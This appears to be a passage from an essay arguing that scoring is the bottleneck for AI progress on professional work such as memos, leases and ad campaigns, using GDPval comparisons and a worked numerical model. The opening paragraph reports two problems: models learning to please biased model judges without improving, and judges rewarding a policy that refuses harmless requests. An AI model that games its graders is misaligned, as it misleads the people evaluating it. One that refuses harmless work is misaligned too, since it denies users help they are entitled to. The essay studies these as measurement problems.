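The evidence for rapid progress comes from the kinds of scorer whose reliability is in question. A model trained with rubrics and model judges may learn to produce whatever those judges score highly, and another judge with similar biases may then give it a higher score even if its work is no better. Judges gave Liu and colleagues' policy high scores for refusing harmless requests, which shows how much such scores can differ from quality. Scoring errors can also hide real progress, as a preference for longer work may have done for Astra on GDPval-AA.

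Two versions of GDPval give different results for how some models compare with people. According to the wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru, the second edition set human experts' work at about 1000 Elo. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 962, so it should beat a professional about 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 was rated 1494, so it should win about 94 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's GDPval results, Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3 per cent of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent.

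The difference between the models is therefore about 50 points on one measure and 18 on the other. Counting ties as successes explains some of this discrepancy, and differences in the software the models used may also contribute. But the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether Gemini 3.1 Pro writes better reports than a professional.

Grading by human experts supports a large improvement up to December 2025. Experts may also favor polished work, but they compared GPT-5.2's work with a professional's and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, had no part in training the model. The 2026 scores deserve less confidence until experts have graded work from the same models blind.

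### Predictions for the memo, the lease and the campaign

The claim that scoring is the bottleneck doesn't lead to a single prediction for a task like the grocer's memo, because some parts of the memo are much easier to score than others.

| Part of the work | Predicted pace | What would speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Memo: sums and citations | About as fast as code | More training and better tools |
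| Memo: covering import rules, rivals and the cost of leaving | Fast until every draft passes the rubric | New criteria based on the latest drafts |
| Memo: choosing what to recommend | Slow | Experts' critiques of recent memos |
| Memo: fitting the advice to this owner | Slow, whatever the scorer | Access to what the owner knows |
| Lease: dates, amounts and clause numbers | About as fast as code | More training and better tools |
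| Lease: including the important clauses | Fast for common clauses, slow for unusual ones | Records of past disputes |
| Lease: deciding what this tenant can skip | Slow | Lawyers' critiques and knowledge of the tenant's business |
| Campaign: prices, length and compulsory wording | About as fast as code | More training and better tools |
| Campaign: getting people to click | Fast for companies with huge audiences, slow for others | More viewers per advertisement |
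| Campaign: tone and lasting effect on the brand | Slow | Long-running studies of customers |

Together, these parts should produce fast progress followed by slow progress. Suppose a memo loses 20 marks for checkable mistakes, 20 for poor coverage and 20 for bad judgement. Each new model removes three quarters of the remaining loss from mistakes, half of the loss from coverage and a tenth of the loss from judgement. The total loss falls from 60 marks to 33, then 22, then 17. The first new model gains 27 marks and the third gains 5, although no part of the work has become harder to improve. After the third model, bad judgement accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining loss.

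GDPval's scores have roughly this shape, but any model's scores would look similar as it approached the top of a scale. To test which explanation is right, a developer could take memos from several generations of models, correct every sum, citation and formatting fault, and ask experts to compare them. If the bottleneck claim is right, the newer memos should beat the older ones by much less than they did before the corrections. If the margin stayed the same, the models' judgement would have been improving too, even without a cheap scorer to train it.
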